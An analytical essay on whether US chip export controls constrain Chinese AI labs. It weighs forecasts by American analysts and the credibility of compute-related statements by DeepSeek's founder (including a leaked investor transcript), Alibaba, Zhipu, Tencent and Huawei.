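*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), took the memo as a sign that China relies on distillation to get round the chip controls. That goes too far, because distillation saves compute and work for any lab, and Allen notes that every major American lab distils its own models. A Chinese lab with plenty of chips would still be tempted to copy a better model.

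### Careers and donors

McGuire spent a decade at the State Department, worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, and returned to State for the first months of Trump's second term, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He therefore knows the subject well, but he worked for the administration that wrote the main chip rules, and he would look worse if those rules had achieved nothing.

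Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a related complaint about Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He says many of the people best able to criticise the company's China paper, including former Biden officials, now work there or hope to. He mainly objects that Anthropic ignores contrary evidence. Ding has a position to defend too, since he wrote a book arguing that technologies like AI take decades to change the balance of power.

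Think tanks disclose some of their funding. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress General Support* lists a grant of $9,341,660 over three years to the institute, which had earlier received $2,215,000. The larger grant was for general support, and the foundation described the earlier one as mainly for work on immigration and scientific research, so neither looks like payment for a view on chips. The Center for a New American Security, where several analysts also favour strict controls, says it is funded by individuals, corporations, foundations and governments, and publishes the full list. CSIS's *Our Donors* lists companies, foundations, and the US and allied governments.

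Chip companies also give money to think tanks. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists Nvidia in its *Funding Policy* among donors who gave between $2,500 and $14,999. Microsoft, Apple and Google Research gave more. A small gift from Nvidia is very weak evidence about what the centre's researchers will say, and a large gift from a foundation with many interests isn't much stronger evidence. Anyone who can rerun McGuire's calculation has little need to know who paid for it, but donors could affect which calculations a think tank chooses to do.

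### Which Chinese statements they believe

On 10 January 2026 several leading Chinese AI scientists spoke at a meeting at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Four days later Pottinger quoted three of them to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Lin Junyang of Alibaba had put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20% at most. Tang Jie of Zhipu had said that the gap might be widening, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent had said that production capacity was the main bottleneck. Pottinger presented all three statements as admissions about computing power, although the words he quoted from Tang don't mention it.

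Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, described Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" as a "rare admission of vulnerability" and treated Chinese dependence on foreign chips as one of the gaps Xi meant. The words he quoted from Xi refer to "basic theory and key core technologies", which is much broader than chips. In the same testimony, he described Huawei's marketing as propaganda meant to make Americans think their hardware lead was shrinking.

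Admissions against interest deserve more credit than boasts, but a Chinese company can also gain by saying it is short of compute. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that the effect of supplying American chips would be "huge, really huge", and who dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own chipmakers. Someone trying to persuade Beijing to allow imports would have reason to say both things. Anthropic questioned the motives only of Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile, whom it described as "likely angling to influence US policymakers".

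Readers also need to treat Chinese labs' statements consistently. If a lab's admission that it is short of chips counts as evidence of a shortage, then a lab's statement that it has enough should count as at least weak evidence against one, provided the lab was free to say otherwise. Someone who treats every worried remark as candid and every confident one as propaganda will become more certain of a shortage whatever the labs say.

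Not everyone on this side does that. Allen reported that Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, had told Xi that his worries about advanced chips had eased and that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. Allen wrote that these predictions "should be taken seriously", though they also suited his argument that Washington had to stop Huawei from becoming a real alternative to Nvidia. McGuire used Huawei's advertised chip speeds even though he thought the real ones were lower, which made his case harder to prove.

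### Forecasts that have started to come due

In early 2025 Allen predicted that stopping large-scale smuggling would be "exceedingly difficult", and he was right. He also expected Huawei and its manufacturer to stay at around 7 nanometres for many years. That forecast has held up so far, since Huang still cited 7-nanometre production when he argued in 2026 that China had enough chips.

Amodei did worse on smuggling. He thought it would be hard to hide even $10 billion of trade, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. SemiAnalysis puts the restricted chips in China at 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips, which would have cost well over $10 billion. One could object that the chips weren't very well hidden, since a research firm was able to count them.

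McGuire said that China's refusal to let in the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), published by ITIF, a think tank that supported some sales, argued that Beijing was protecting its own chipmakers. Washington then offered the H200, and Chinese companies eventually bought some, which fits McGuire's reading. But purchases were small until the autumn of 2026, and a government holding out for better chips should have wanted them quickly. American conditions caused some of the delay, so the evidence doesn't settle what Beijing's motive was, and McGuire's "almost certainly" was too strong.

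The most alarming estimates about H200 sales depended on conditions that never arose. McGuire worked out the effect of selling China three million in 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Institute for Progress expected China to buy more than two million within a year if sales were unrestricted. In the two quarters to October 2026, Nvidia sold China less than $3.3 billion of licensed Hopper chips. Even at $10,000 each, far below the usual price, that is fewer than 330,000 chips. Sales were restricted, so the low total doesn't refute either estimate, but it does mean that China had not legally bought chips in the feared numbers by then.

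Ding mocks Anthropic for moving its forecast for transformative AI from 2026–2027 to 2028. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic wrote that it expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, and the earlier window has another year left.

Amodei's most useful forecasts were about the gap between the two countries. In January 2025 he guessed that the leading American labs had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he expected the gap to "grow greatly" because of the controls. If the minutes of Liang's meeting are right, it had grown to about twenty times by 2026. Amodei's starting figure is doubtful because it rested on SemiAnalysis's count, but he was probably right that the gap would grow.

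He also expected that several companies could make good reasoning models only for a short time, until training became much more expensive. That forecast has failed so far. In January 2025 he said DeepSeek matched American models that were seven to ten months older, and in May 2026 Anthropic said American labs led Chinese labs by "at least several months".

If Liang's figure already includes the smuggled chips, smuggling alone can't explain why DeepSeek kept up. Distillation, rented compute and clever engineering may explain some of it. A twentyfold difference in compute may also matter less to the quality of a model than Amodei thought, at least over a year or two. So far, supporters of controls have been better at predicting how many chips Chinese labs would have than what those labs could do with them.

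## What DeepSeek's founder told investors

People on both sides of the export control debate quote Liang Wenfeng, who founded and runs DeepSeek. He knows how many chips his company has and what its researchers would do with more, while Nvidia, US officials and think tanks have to estimate both.

The founder's most quoted remark comes from July 2024, half a year before the R1 model made DeepSeek famous. When a Chinese interviewer asked whether he planned to raise money, he replied, "Money has never been the problem for us", and said the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips. The quotation is from the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

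Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, was funding DeepSeek at the time, so it isn't surprising that he said he could do without investors. His complaint about chips is more informative, because he had no funding round to promote and gained nothing obvious by telling customers that his company couldn't get the hardware it wanted.

He didn't blame chips for everything. In the same interview he said that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the know-how to organise talented people, not capital. He also guessed that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He thought weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement, and poorer use of data doubled it again. On that estimate, a Chinese lab with as many chips as an American one would still have been behind.

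Less than two years later, Liang was asking investors for more than 50 billion yuan. The record of what he told them is far more detailed than the interview, but also less certain.

### Is the transcript genuine?

On the night of 22 July 2026, what appeared to be a transcript of Liang's meeting with investors in DeepSeek's first funding round began to spread as a PDF through Chinese chat groups. According to the file, the meeting took place on 20 May. Liang spoke for about two and a half hours and then took questions for about an hour. The financial news service Yicai reported on the minutes, and Tencent's technology news outlet sorted Liang's remarks into 118 extracts. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) gives them in English.

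In a note at the top of *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), the editors of the Chinese business site 虎嗅 warned readers to treat the text with caution. Software transcribed the speech and AI tidied it up, without separating the speakers, so names and figures might be wrong. The editors had not heard a recording or received confirmation from DeepSeek.

Some of the errors are easy to spot. Wu points out a passage in which Liang seems to praise keeping models closed, the reverse of what he says elsewhere. In the questions and answers translated by The Low Down, a newsletter from Momentum Works, an investor asks about coding agents catching up with the "MILES/office level". The transcription software probably misheard the names of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Opus, though the translators took "MILES" to be DeepSeek's own training software. Mistakes like these suggest that a real recording existed, since a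 forger would have had to invent them. They also mean that a digit could be wrong without anyone noticing.

Three days after the leak, Fan and Li (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round. People familiar with the matter told them that Liang's frustration with online reports of his comments was part of the reason. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript.

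His anger is only weak evidence that the transcript is genuine, because a founder would also be angry about a forgery. To use invented numbers, if he would react this way 60% of the time to a genuine transcript and 40% of the time to a fake, someone who began at 50% should become 60% confident that it is genuine. DeepSeek's failure to deny it is stronger evidence. If the company would stay silent 80% of the time about a genuine transcript and 30% of the time about a fake, the anger and the silence together should raise that person's confidence to about 80%. But DeepSeek seldom talks to the press, so it might have ignored a forgery too.

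The best evidence comes from an institution that invested in DeepSeek. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported for China's National Business Daily that the institution had checked the text and confirmed that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. They did not name the institution.

Two accounts published on 18 June, before the leak, are also consistent with it. *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) described a "four-hour meeting" that was already well known among investors. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors in May of his commitment to artificial general intelligence. A forger could have drawn on accounts like these, but would still have had to write about 34,000 characters that an actual investor would accept.

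The meeting therefore very likely happened, and the transcript very likely gives the gist of what Liang said. Individual figures are less certain, and the many articles that repeat them all rely on the same text.

### Twenty thousand chips

The most useful figure in the transcript is Liang's count of about 20,000 H-series equivalents, most of them newly delivered. Nvidia's first licensed H200s reached China in a quarter that began on 27 April, and the meeting took place about three weeks after that date. Either DeepSeek received thousands of them within those three weeks, or many of its new chips came some other way.

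Another passage suggests the other way might be to acquire restricted chips. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He presumably meant chips that US rules kept out of China, although Beijing has also restricted purchases from Nvidia.

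If the software transcribed that phrase correctly, it is a statement against interest, because it could get DeepSeek and its suppliers into trouble and it undermines the excuse that the company cannot get good chips. It also fits the press reports of smuggled chips that US politicians have cited. But "some" is too vague to show much about how far diversion has eased the shortage.

Liang said that more compute would give DeepSeek better models and that only a lack of it kept the company from scaling up, according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), a set of excerpts from a Chinese news site. He said DeepSeek had sized its models to fit its resources and had never thought the models big enough. In his view, Chinese labs had not come near the limits of scaling that people in Silicon Valley may discuss. He also attributed the difference in talent to compute, because researchers with fewer chips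 can run fewer experiments.

### What the largest models would take

American labs don't publish the size of their models, so Liang's figure of 800 billion active parameters for the largest was an expert estimate. He said DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s to train a model of that size, not counting research. The sentence compares the model with one as big as "AI", where Liang must have named a company, so the software garbled at least one word. The figures are probably right, because according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a longer set of excerpts, he also said that four Huawei cards do the work of one Nvidia card, which is the same ratio.

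The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation. Each Blackwell chip does roughly two to four times the work of a Hopper (H-series) chip, depending on the kind of arithmetic. Fifty thousand GB300s would equal 100,000 to 200,000 Hoppers, or five to ten times what DeepSeek had.

A rough calculation shows what the difference would mean in practice. Suppose DeepSeek trained an 800-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training, this takes

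6 × (800 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

If each H-series chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed, then 20,000 chips would need about seven months to train the giant model. That is barely feasible but unwise, because the chips couldn't serve users or run experiments during that time, and a serious mistake could waste much of a year. The larger cluster would finish in three to six weeks. A model with 50 billion active parameters, which is closer to what Chinese labs build, would take about two weeks on DeepSeek's existing chips.

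Liang's claim that all 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) would not pay for such a model is harder to accept. Huang quoted $3 million for one of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell systems. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost about $2.1 billion. Buildings, power equipment and networks would add a lot, but probably not another $5 billion.

Liang may have been counting the cost of the experiments that come before a large training run. He may also have meant the price of chips for a Chinese buyer, who has to go through middlemen or rent them abroad. If so, the export controls were part of the reason DeepSeek couldn't afford the model. He may have had inference in mind as well, since he added that DeepSeek couldn't afford to run the model even if it could assemble enough hardware. His remark therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek couldn't have afforded such a model if it had been able to buy Nvidia's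 chips at the American price.

DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company would buy as many chips as it could get at a reasonable price. Ideally, he said, it would spend all the money within six months, because Nvidia cards were a better use for it than a bank account. He would have no need to say this if DeepSeek could order any quantity immediately. In the short run, DeepSeek seems to have been limited by the supply of chips at a price it would accept. Money would become the tighter limit only if it tried to match the largest American labs.

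### What else holds DeepSeek back

Liang's own answers to investors' questions don't support his claim that every gap with the United States comes down to compute.

High-quality data is the clearest exception. To improve a model after its main training, labs pay skilled people to write and grade examples. Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on this. In one answer he said that DeepSeek lacked the capital to label as much data as American companies, and that the work cost as much in China as in the United States. In another he said the bottleneck was time, since Chinese labs had been doing this work for only about half a year. The pace, he said in The Low Down's translation, had "a ceiling that isn't set by money or cards". He expected Chinese labs to largely solve the problem within a year.

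These answers conflict over money, but he didn't blame a lack of chips in either of them. Few founders would volunteer to investors that half of their best researchers spend their days labelling data, so this admission deserves a good deal of weight. DeepSeek could still be short of compute as well as good data, in which case it would get less out of extra chips until its data improved.

Liang also said that exploratory research takes very few chips because it depends on ideas. That seems to contradict his claim that a lack of compute had held back Chinese researchers by limiting their experiments. Both could be true if a researcher can try out a new idea on a handful of chips but needs thousands to find out whether it works in a large model.

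Liang was much less worried about inference. He said that demand, not compute, would limit DeepSeek's revenue from business customers, according to 李 and 温. DeepSeek had first set a high price for one of its models because it feared too much demand, and later cut the price to a quarter of that. A company with too few chips to serve its users would not normally cut its prices. But he also said that revenue could reach several hundred million dollars a year if demand kept growing and DeepSeek could buy more chips, so he was not claiming that the company had plenty of spare compute.

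Liang also gave investors a reason for the shortage that is unrelated to US policy. He said China had too many companies building large models, while the United States had perhaps three, so each Chinese lab got a smaller share of the country's resources. This claim deserves a little less weight because Liang would gain if his weaker competitors gave up. But the arithmetic is right, because a country's best lab gets less compute if a dozen labs share the supply.

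### How far behind?

Liang's estimates of DeepSeek's lag behind American labs are much less consistent than his count of its chips. Zhang reported 12 to 18 months. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gave the range as six to 18. In the excerpts that 凤凰网科技 published, Liang says 12 months, then 12 to 18, then six to 12, and finally sums up DeepSeek as two years behind with a twentieth of the compute. The editors may have joined remarks from different parts of the meeting, or Liang may have been thinking aloud about different lags, such as those in research and in finished products.

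A twentyfold saving is less impressive the longer a lab lags behind its rivals. If training costs fall about fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a lab that matches its rivals a year late needs only a quarter of the compute they used, even with ordinary methods. The table shows how much of the twentyfold saving would remain to be explained for different lags.

| DeepSeek's lag | Saving from arriving late | Saving left to explain |
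|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 14 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 5 times |
| 18 months | 8 times | 2.5 times |
| 24 months | 16 times | 1.25 times |

If DeepSeek was two years behind, it was using its compute about as well as any competent lab could. If it was only a few months behind, it either had far better methods than the American labs or got a lot of help from their published research and their models' answers.

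The figure of one-twentieth is probably rough. If DeepSeek's 20,000 chips were a twentieth of a leading American lab's, that lab would have had only about 400,000. At Huang's price, 1% of what the four largest American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 would buy roughly that many chips. Liang may have been comparing the compute behind particular models, or how much compute the labs had before DeepSeek's latest deliveries. He called the comparison a story that DeepSeek wanted to rewrite by cutting the lag to six months or even three.

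By one measure, a Chinese lab has already done so. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026.

This doesn't prove that Liang was wrong in May. He was talking about DeepSeek, and the gap may have narrowed since then. Raschka could compare only released models, and American labs have stronger ones that they haven't released. Labs can also tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Still, a two-year lag is unlikely to shrink to three months in half a year, so the upper end of Liang's range was probably too pessimistic, at least for the best Chinese lab.

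The short lag also casts doubt on his claim that compute explains everything. If labs with a small fraction of the compute can come within three months of the leaders on public tests, either those tests fail to measure much of the benefit of extra compute or compute matters less than he said. He could still be right that DeepSeek would build better models with more chips.

### What Liang stood to gain

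A founder raising money to buy chips has an obvious reason to say that the company lacks chips, since investors can fix that weakness. This explanation also avoids blaming his employees. Liang told the meeting that keeping his team together was DeepSeek's one core interest, and saying that American researchers were better would hardly have helped with that.

Liang also had reasons to play the shortage down. If US law is the obstacle, investors can't remove it with money, and they may prefer to back a company that doesn't have the problem. If he were inventing a shortage, he would probably have chosen one that 50 billion yuan could fix. Instead, he told investors that their money would not be enough to train a model as large as the leading ones.

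This was less of a sacrifice for Liang than it would be for most founders. Liu reported that more than a hundred institutions had been involved in the financing, and with that many Liang could risk putting some of them off. He was also the largest investor, with 20 billion yuan, so he evidently did not think the shortage would ruin the company.

The leak also did DeepSeek no lasting harm. The company had reopened talks on its second round by early August, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026). By the end of October it had reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15.8 billion, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. Investors who could read about the shortage gave the company twice as much as before. Liang could not have known in May that this would happen, but it suggests that admitting to a chip shortage harms the head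 of a Chinese lab less than one might expect.

His motives cast more doubt on some of his statements than on others. The count of 20,000 chips deserves considerable weight, subject to the doubts about the transcript, because large investors can ask to see a company's records and a founder who lied to them about its main asset would be taking a serious risk. His claim that compute explains every difference with the United States deserves little weight, because nobody can audit it, it suited him, and it conflicted with his other answers.

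The claim that DeepSeek could build better models with more compute is more credible because the company said much the same when it was not seeking investors. It did so in the 2024 interview and in its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model. In the report, DeepSeek's researchers conceded that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because they had used less compute to train it, and said they planned to use more in future. A technical report is a poor place to make excuses, since other researchers can test the model and estimate how much compute it took. The researchers may still have preferred to blame the size of the training run rather than their methods.

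### Did he make the case for export controls?

American supporters of strict controls have cited Liang to support their case since early 2025. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) cites his 2024 complaint as an open acknowledgement that the embargo on high-end chips was DeepSeek's main constraint. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* also quotes it, arguing that the controls had not yet had time to take full effect. It argues that new chips take two to three years to develop and deliver, so the American lead would show only as China's stockpiled chips aged.

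These supporters can also quote the 2026 transcript, in which Liang described a large gap in compute and listed US purchase restrictions among its causes. Opponents of the controls could quote it too. Liang said that Huawei's 950 supernode, a system that links many of its chips, could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at a somewhat higher price. He expected the software for Chinese chips to stop being a problem within a year, partly because AI can now write much of it. Production capacity would then be the main constraint. He also said that DeepSeek was buying Huawei's chips mainly to help Huawei build up that software. This is close to Huang's warning that Chinese labs without access to Nvidia would make its rival's chips work.

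Liang had political reasons to be generous about Huawei, since a state AI fund was among his investors and Beijing wants Chinese labs to use Chinese chips, so the drawbacks he mentioned are more credible. He said Huawei needed four chips to match one of Nvidia's and was delivering them two years after Nvidia. He would write off a Huawei card after three years at most, versus five for an Nvidia card, because by then it would use too much electricity for the work it did.

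Liang's remarks to investors are strong evidence that DeepSeek has far less compute than its American rivals and would use more if it had it. They are weaker evidence of how much of the shortage the export controls cause, because he also blamed China's lower investment and its crowded industry. He didn't tell investors whether he thought the controls were wise. Supporters of the controls can point out that he would rather have Nvidia's chips, while opponents can point out that he is helping Huawei replace them.

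## What other Chinese AI companies say in public and to shareholders

Liang Wenfeng spoke to investors privately, and DeepSeek has not confirmed what he said. Leaders of other Chinese AI companies have talked about compute at conferences and on earnings calls, so there is much less doubt about what they said. But their audiences also included Beijing, customers and rivals.

### The panel at Tsinghua

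On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, an AI company that grew out of the university, held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. Four days later, Matt Pottinger quoted three of the speakers to Congress as evidence that Chinese labs were short of compute. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), an English translation of about half the transcript, shows that the speakers disagreed more than his quotations suggested.

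The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, called this "a dangerous question" because speakers at such events aren't supposed to pour cold water on everything. He said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times "ours", and that American labs put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models, while serving customers took up the vast majority of his own. When Li pressed him for a number, Lin said 20% and added that this was already very optimistic.

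Lin was in a good position to know how Qwen used its compute, but he could only estimate how much the Americans had. His range is wide enough to include both Liang's twentyfold gap and Jensen Huang's hundredfold one. It is also unclear whether "ours" meant Alibaba's compute or China's. His remark about serving customers is therefore more useful than the ratio.

In a talk earlier that day, Lin mentioned that his team had once tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it lacked the resources to run every experiment on one with 7 billion. He was explaining why Qwen had released such a small model, so he had little reason to exaggerate. But this was in 2023, and labs with plenty of chips also test ideas on small models first.

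Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, thought China's chances were quite high. Pottinger quoted him as saying that production capacity was the main bottleneck. In the transcript, Yao introduced the subject with "If compute ultimately becomes the bottleneck". He also named software as a bottleneck and said American businesses were more willing to pay for AI. He thought a bigger problem than any of these was that China might lack people willing to take big risks on unproven ideas. Once someone else had shown that an idea worked, he said, Chinese teams could do better with very few GPUs.

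Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said that the gap with the United States "might still be widening". He reasoned that most American models are closed, so China's success with open models makes the gap look smaller than it is. He didn't blame chips for the gap. He also warned that a company could spend one or two billion on making models bigger and get very little back unless it had new ideas. In May, Liang told his investors nearly the opposite, that Chinese labs had not come near the limits of scaling.

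Some news reports made the three executives sound more alike than they were. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, gave Lin's odds as less than 20% and reported that the executives had pointed to US export controls as a decisive factor. None of the three mentioned the controls when answering the question about China's chances, although Yao mentioned lithography machines, which print circuits on chips and are among the tools the controls restrict. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* described Yao as calling three to five years a realistic time for China to catch up, but that period came from Li's question.

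### Why admit it?

The speakers may have wanted help from the Chinese government. Tang noted that Lin was spending his time on work for customers, and said the government might be able to give people like Lin more room for creative work. Li closed the panel by calling for more money and compute for China's AI industry. Tang's company, Zhipu, sells largely to state customers, so he had a particular reason to care what officials thought.

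It's less likely that they were trying to get Washington to loosen its rules. They were speaking Chinese to a Chinese audience, and saying that the controls have left China far behind gives American officials a reason to keep them. Pottinger used their remarks to argue for keeping the controls.

Excuse-making is harder to rule out, because Lin could have blamed a lack of compute for any disappointing Qwen model. Tang could have made the same excuse, but he didn't attribute the gap to chips.

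The speakers also had reasons not to talk about a compute shortage. Beijing wants its technology companies to show that they can manage without America, and a patriotic audience doesn't like to hear that China has at most a one-in-five chance. Saying that American labs have far more compute for research, as Lin did, also makes it harder for Alibaba to recruit young researchers who are choosing between it and an American lab. Yao, the optimist, was making his first public appearance in his new role at Tencent, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026).

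Tang, Zhipu's founder, risked annoying the company's new shareholders by saying that the gap might be widening. Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had raised more than $1 billion between them by listing in Hong Kong that same week.

All this makes the speakers credible when they say that China was behind, but they conceded little by saying so, because public tests of the models already showed it. Lin's claim that compute was one of the reasons deserves moderate weight. Yao's and Tang's answers support it less than Pottinger suggested, and the three weren't fully independent, since Lin mentioned Yao by name when he took up Yao's point about lithography.

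### Where Alibaba's compute went

Lin may also have been speaking to his own bosses. On 4 March 2026 he announced that he was leaving Alibaba, which rattled China's AI industry, according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026). KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* (2026) describes an emergency staff meeting that Alibaba called the same day. Some employees asked why outside customers, including startups, could easily buy compute from Alibaba Cloud while Alibaba's own teams lacked enough.

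Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's chief technology officer, replied that the Qwen team had long worked with limited resources and that the difference had several historical causes, but he did not say that Alibaba had no chips to give the team.

Suppose Alibaba has 100 units of compute, sells 85 to customers and leaves 15 for Qwen. It could double Qwen's share without importing any chips by selling 70 instead. It would lose revenue, and its managers evidently didn't think the research was worth the loss. Lin's complaint is therefore good evidence that Qwen was short of compute for research, but much weaker evidence of how much compute Alibaba had, let alone China.

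The shortage was still real. Alibaba would have had less need to choose between its customers and its researchers if it could have bought as many good chips as it wanted at American prices. The employees' question shows only that a lab can be short of compute because of its owner's decisions as well as the US government's.

Lin's interests have changed since he left. In August he announced his own company, Pragmatik Labs, whose investors include Tencent and a fund financed entirely by the Shanghai government, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*. By November investors valued it at $5 billion, according to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026).

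On 26 March, in his first long post after leaving Alibaba, he wrote only about the direction of research, according to Wallstreetcn's *腾讯投了林俊旸1.4亿！前千问负责人创业，估值135亿* (2026). Had he repeated his complaint about compute there, it would have been stronger evidence than his January remark, because he no longer had an Alibaba budget to argue over. Its absence proves very little, since he may have had his next investors in mind or simply wanted to write about research.

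### Huawei's assurances

The best-known Chinese statement on the other side came from Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who reportedly assured Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was less worried about advanced chips than before and was aiming for 70% self-sufficiency by 2028.

Ren knows how many chips Huawei can make and what limits its production. He also gains a great deal if Xi believes him, because Beijing subsidises chipmakers and can press Chinese companies to buy from them. Telling a leader that his favourite project is going well seldom carries immediate risk. But Ren gave Xi a number and a date, and Xi is better able than most to check whether Huawei delivered, so the claim could become risky for Ren by 2028.

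Even if Ren was right, Chinese labs could have been short of compute when he spoke. He was talking about chips in general, not AI chips, and a target of 70% three years later implies that China was then well below it. His words are better evidence of where Chinese chipmaking was heading than of what a lab could buy in 2025.

Huawei's claims about its own products deserve more trust when customers can test them. A lab that buys Huawei's chips soon finds out how fast they run, so Huawei can't overstate their speed to customers for long. Outsiders can't check as easily, so a buyer's judgement, such as Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one of Nvidia's, is better evidence for them than an advertisement.

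### "Enough chips"

Tencent is a better witness than Huawei on whether a Chinese company can get enough chips, because Tencent mostly buys them while Huawei sells them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts for years that it could. After the United States restricted Nvidia's H800 in 2023, he said Tencent had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for "at least a couple more generations", according to South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*. Sun (2025) reported that in May 2025, a month after Washington restricted the H20, he again said Tencent had enough high-end chips for a few more generations of training. Li (2025), in *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models*, quoted him telling analysts that August, "We do have enough chips for training".

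In November 2025 an analyst asked whether Tencent was spending too little on AI and might lose the market to bolder companies. Tencent answered that there was "no insufficiency of GPUs for us at this moment", according to the machine transcript in AllMind's *Q3 2025 Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings Call*.

These are the strongest Chinese statements against a shortage. Lau could find out exactly how many chips Tencent had, and an executive who knowingly misleads shareholders can face lawsuits or penalties. But a company can always fit its plans to the chips it has and then say it has enough. In May 2025 Lau said Tencent was moving away from the American belief that training needs ever larger clusters, and that it could get very good results with a smaller one. He may have sincerely believed this, but a company that couldn't get a larger cluster would be likely to say the same. Either way, Tencent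 could have had enough chips for its plans and still have built better models with more.

Tencent reported on its November 2025 call that operating capital spending had fallen 18% from a year earlier, to 12 billion yuan, which its finance chief said was "primarily due to supply chain changes". Spending for the whole year would also fall short of what the company had told investors to expect. According to Briefly's *Tencent Q3 financials surge*, Lau described Tencent's GPUs as "sufficient for internal use", which leaves open whether it had enough for its cloud customers. The spending figures are more revealing than that reassurance, because Tencent was apparently buying less equipment than it had planned as a result of supply problems.

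A year later Lau changed his answer. On 18 November 2026, two days after the US announced its rule on rented compute, he said that the next version of Hunyuan would take longer to train, but not how much longer. The commentator 卫夕指北 (2026) notes in *小微日活3000万* that Tencent had been releasing a major version about every two months, most recently Hy4 on 4 November, and that the market had expected Hy5 around the turn of the year. If Hy5 comes out in January, the delay will have been small.

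Lau had some incentive to blame Washington. Tencent's quarterly revenue had missed market expectations, and its new AI products had reduced operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan. He also said the rule set back everyone in China, which makes a delay easier for shareholders to accept because it implies that no Chinese rival will get ahead.

Lau's warning is more believable because he had played down the effects of new restrictions in 2023 and 2025. An executive who complained about every American rule would tell listeners little by complaining again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lau would announce a delay 70% of the time if the new rule slowed Tencent's training and 10% of the time if it didn't. A listener who was 50% confident that the rule slowed training should be about 88% confident after hearing him announce a delay. Tencent also took some action in response to the recent changes.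 James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said it was leaving some compute contracts that it had already paid for.

In the same quarter, Tencent was renting more of its GPUs to outside customers, and its revenue from this had risen by more than 30% in three months. This is some evidence against a shortage, because a company that badly needed compute for its own models would normally keep its chips. But Mitchell said that a given number of GPUs now produced far more tokens than before, which may have left Tencent with spare chips for inference. Those chips aren't necessarily the ones it needs for a large training run.

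Tencent also needed the money. It went from having 146.9 billion yuan more cash than debt at the end of March to having 13.7 billion more debt than cash at the end of September, mainly because it paid in advance for compute. In the previous quarter, managers had said they could resell compute bought a few months earlier at a profit of more than 30%, but that they wouldn't. That margin suggests buyers were competing for compute even before the new rule.

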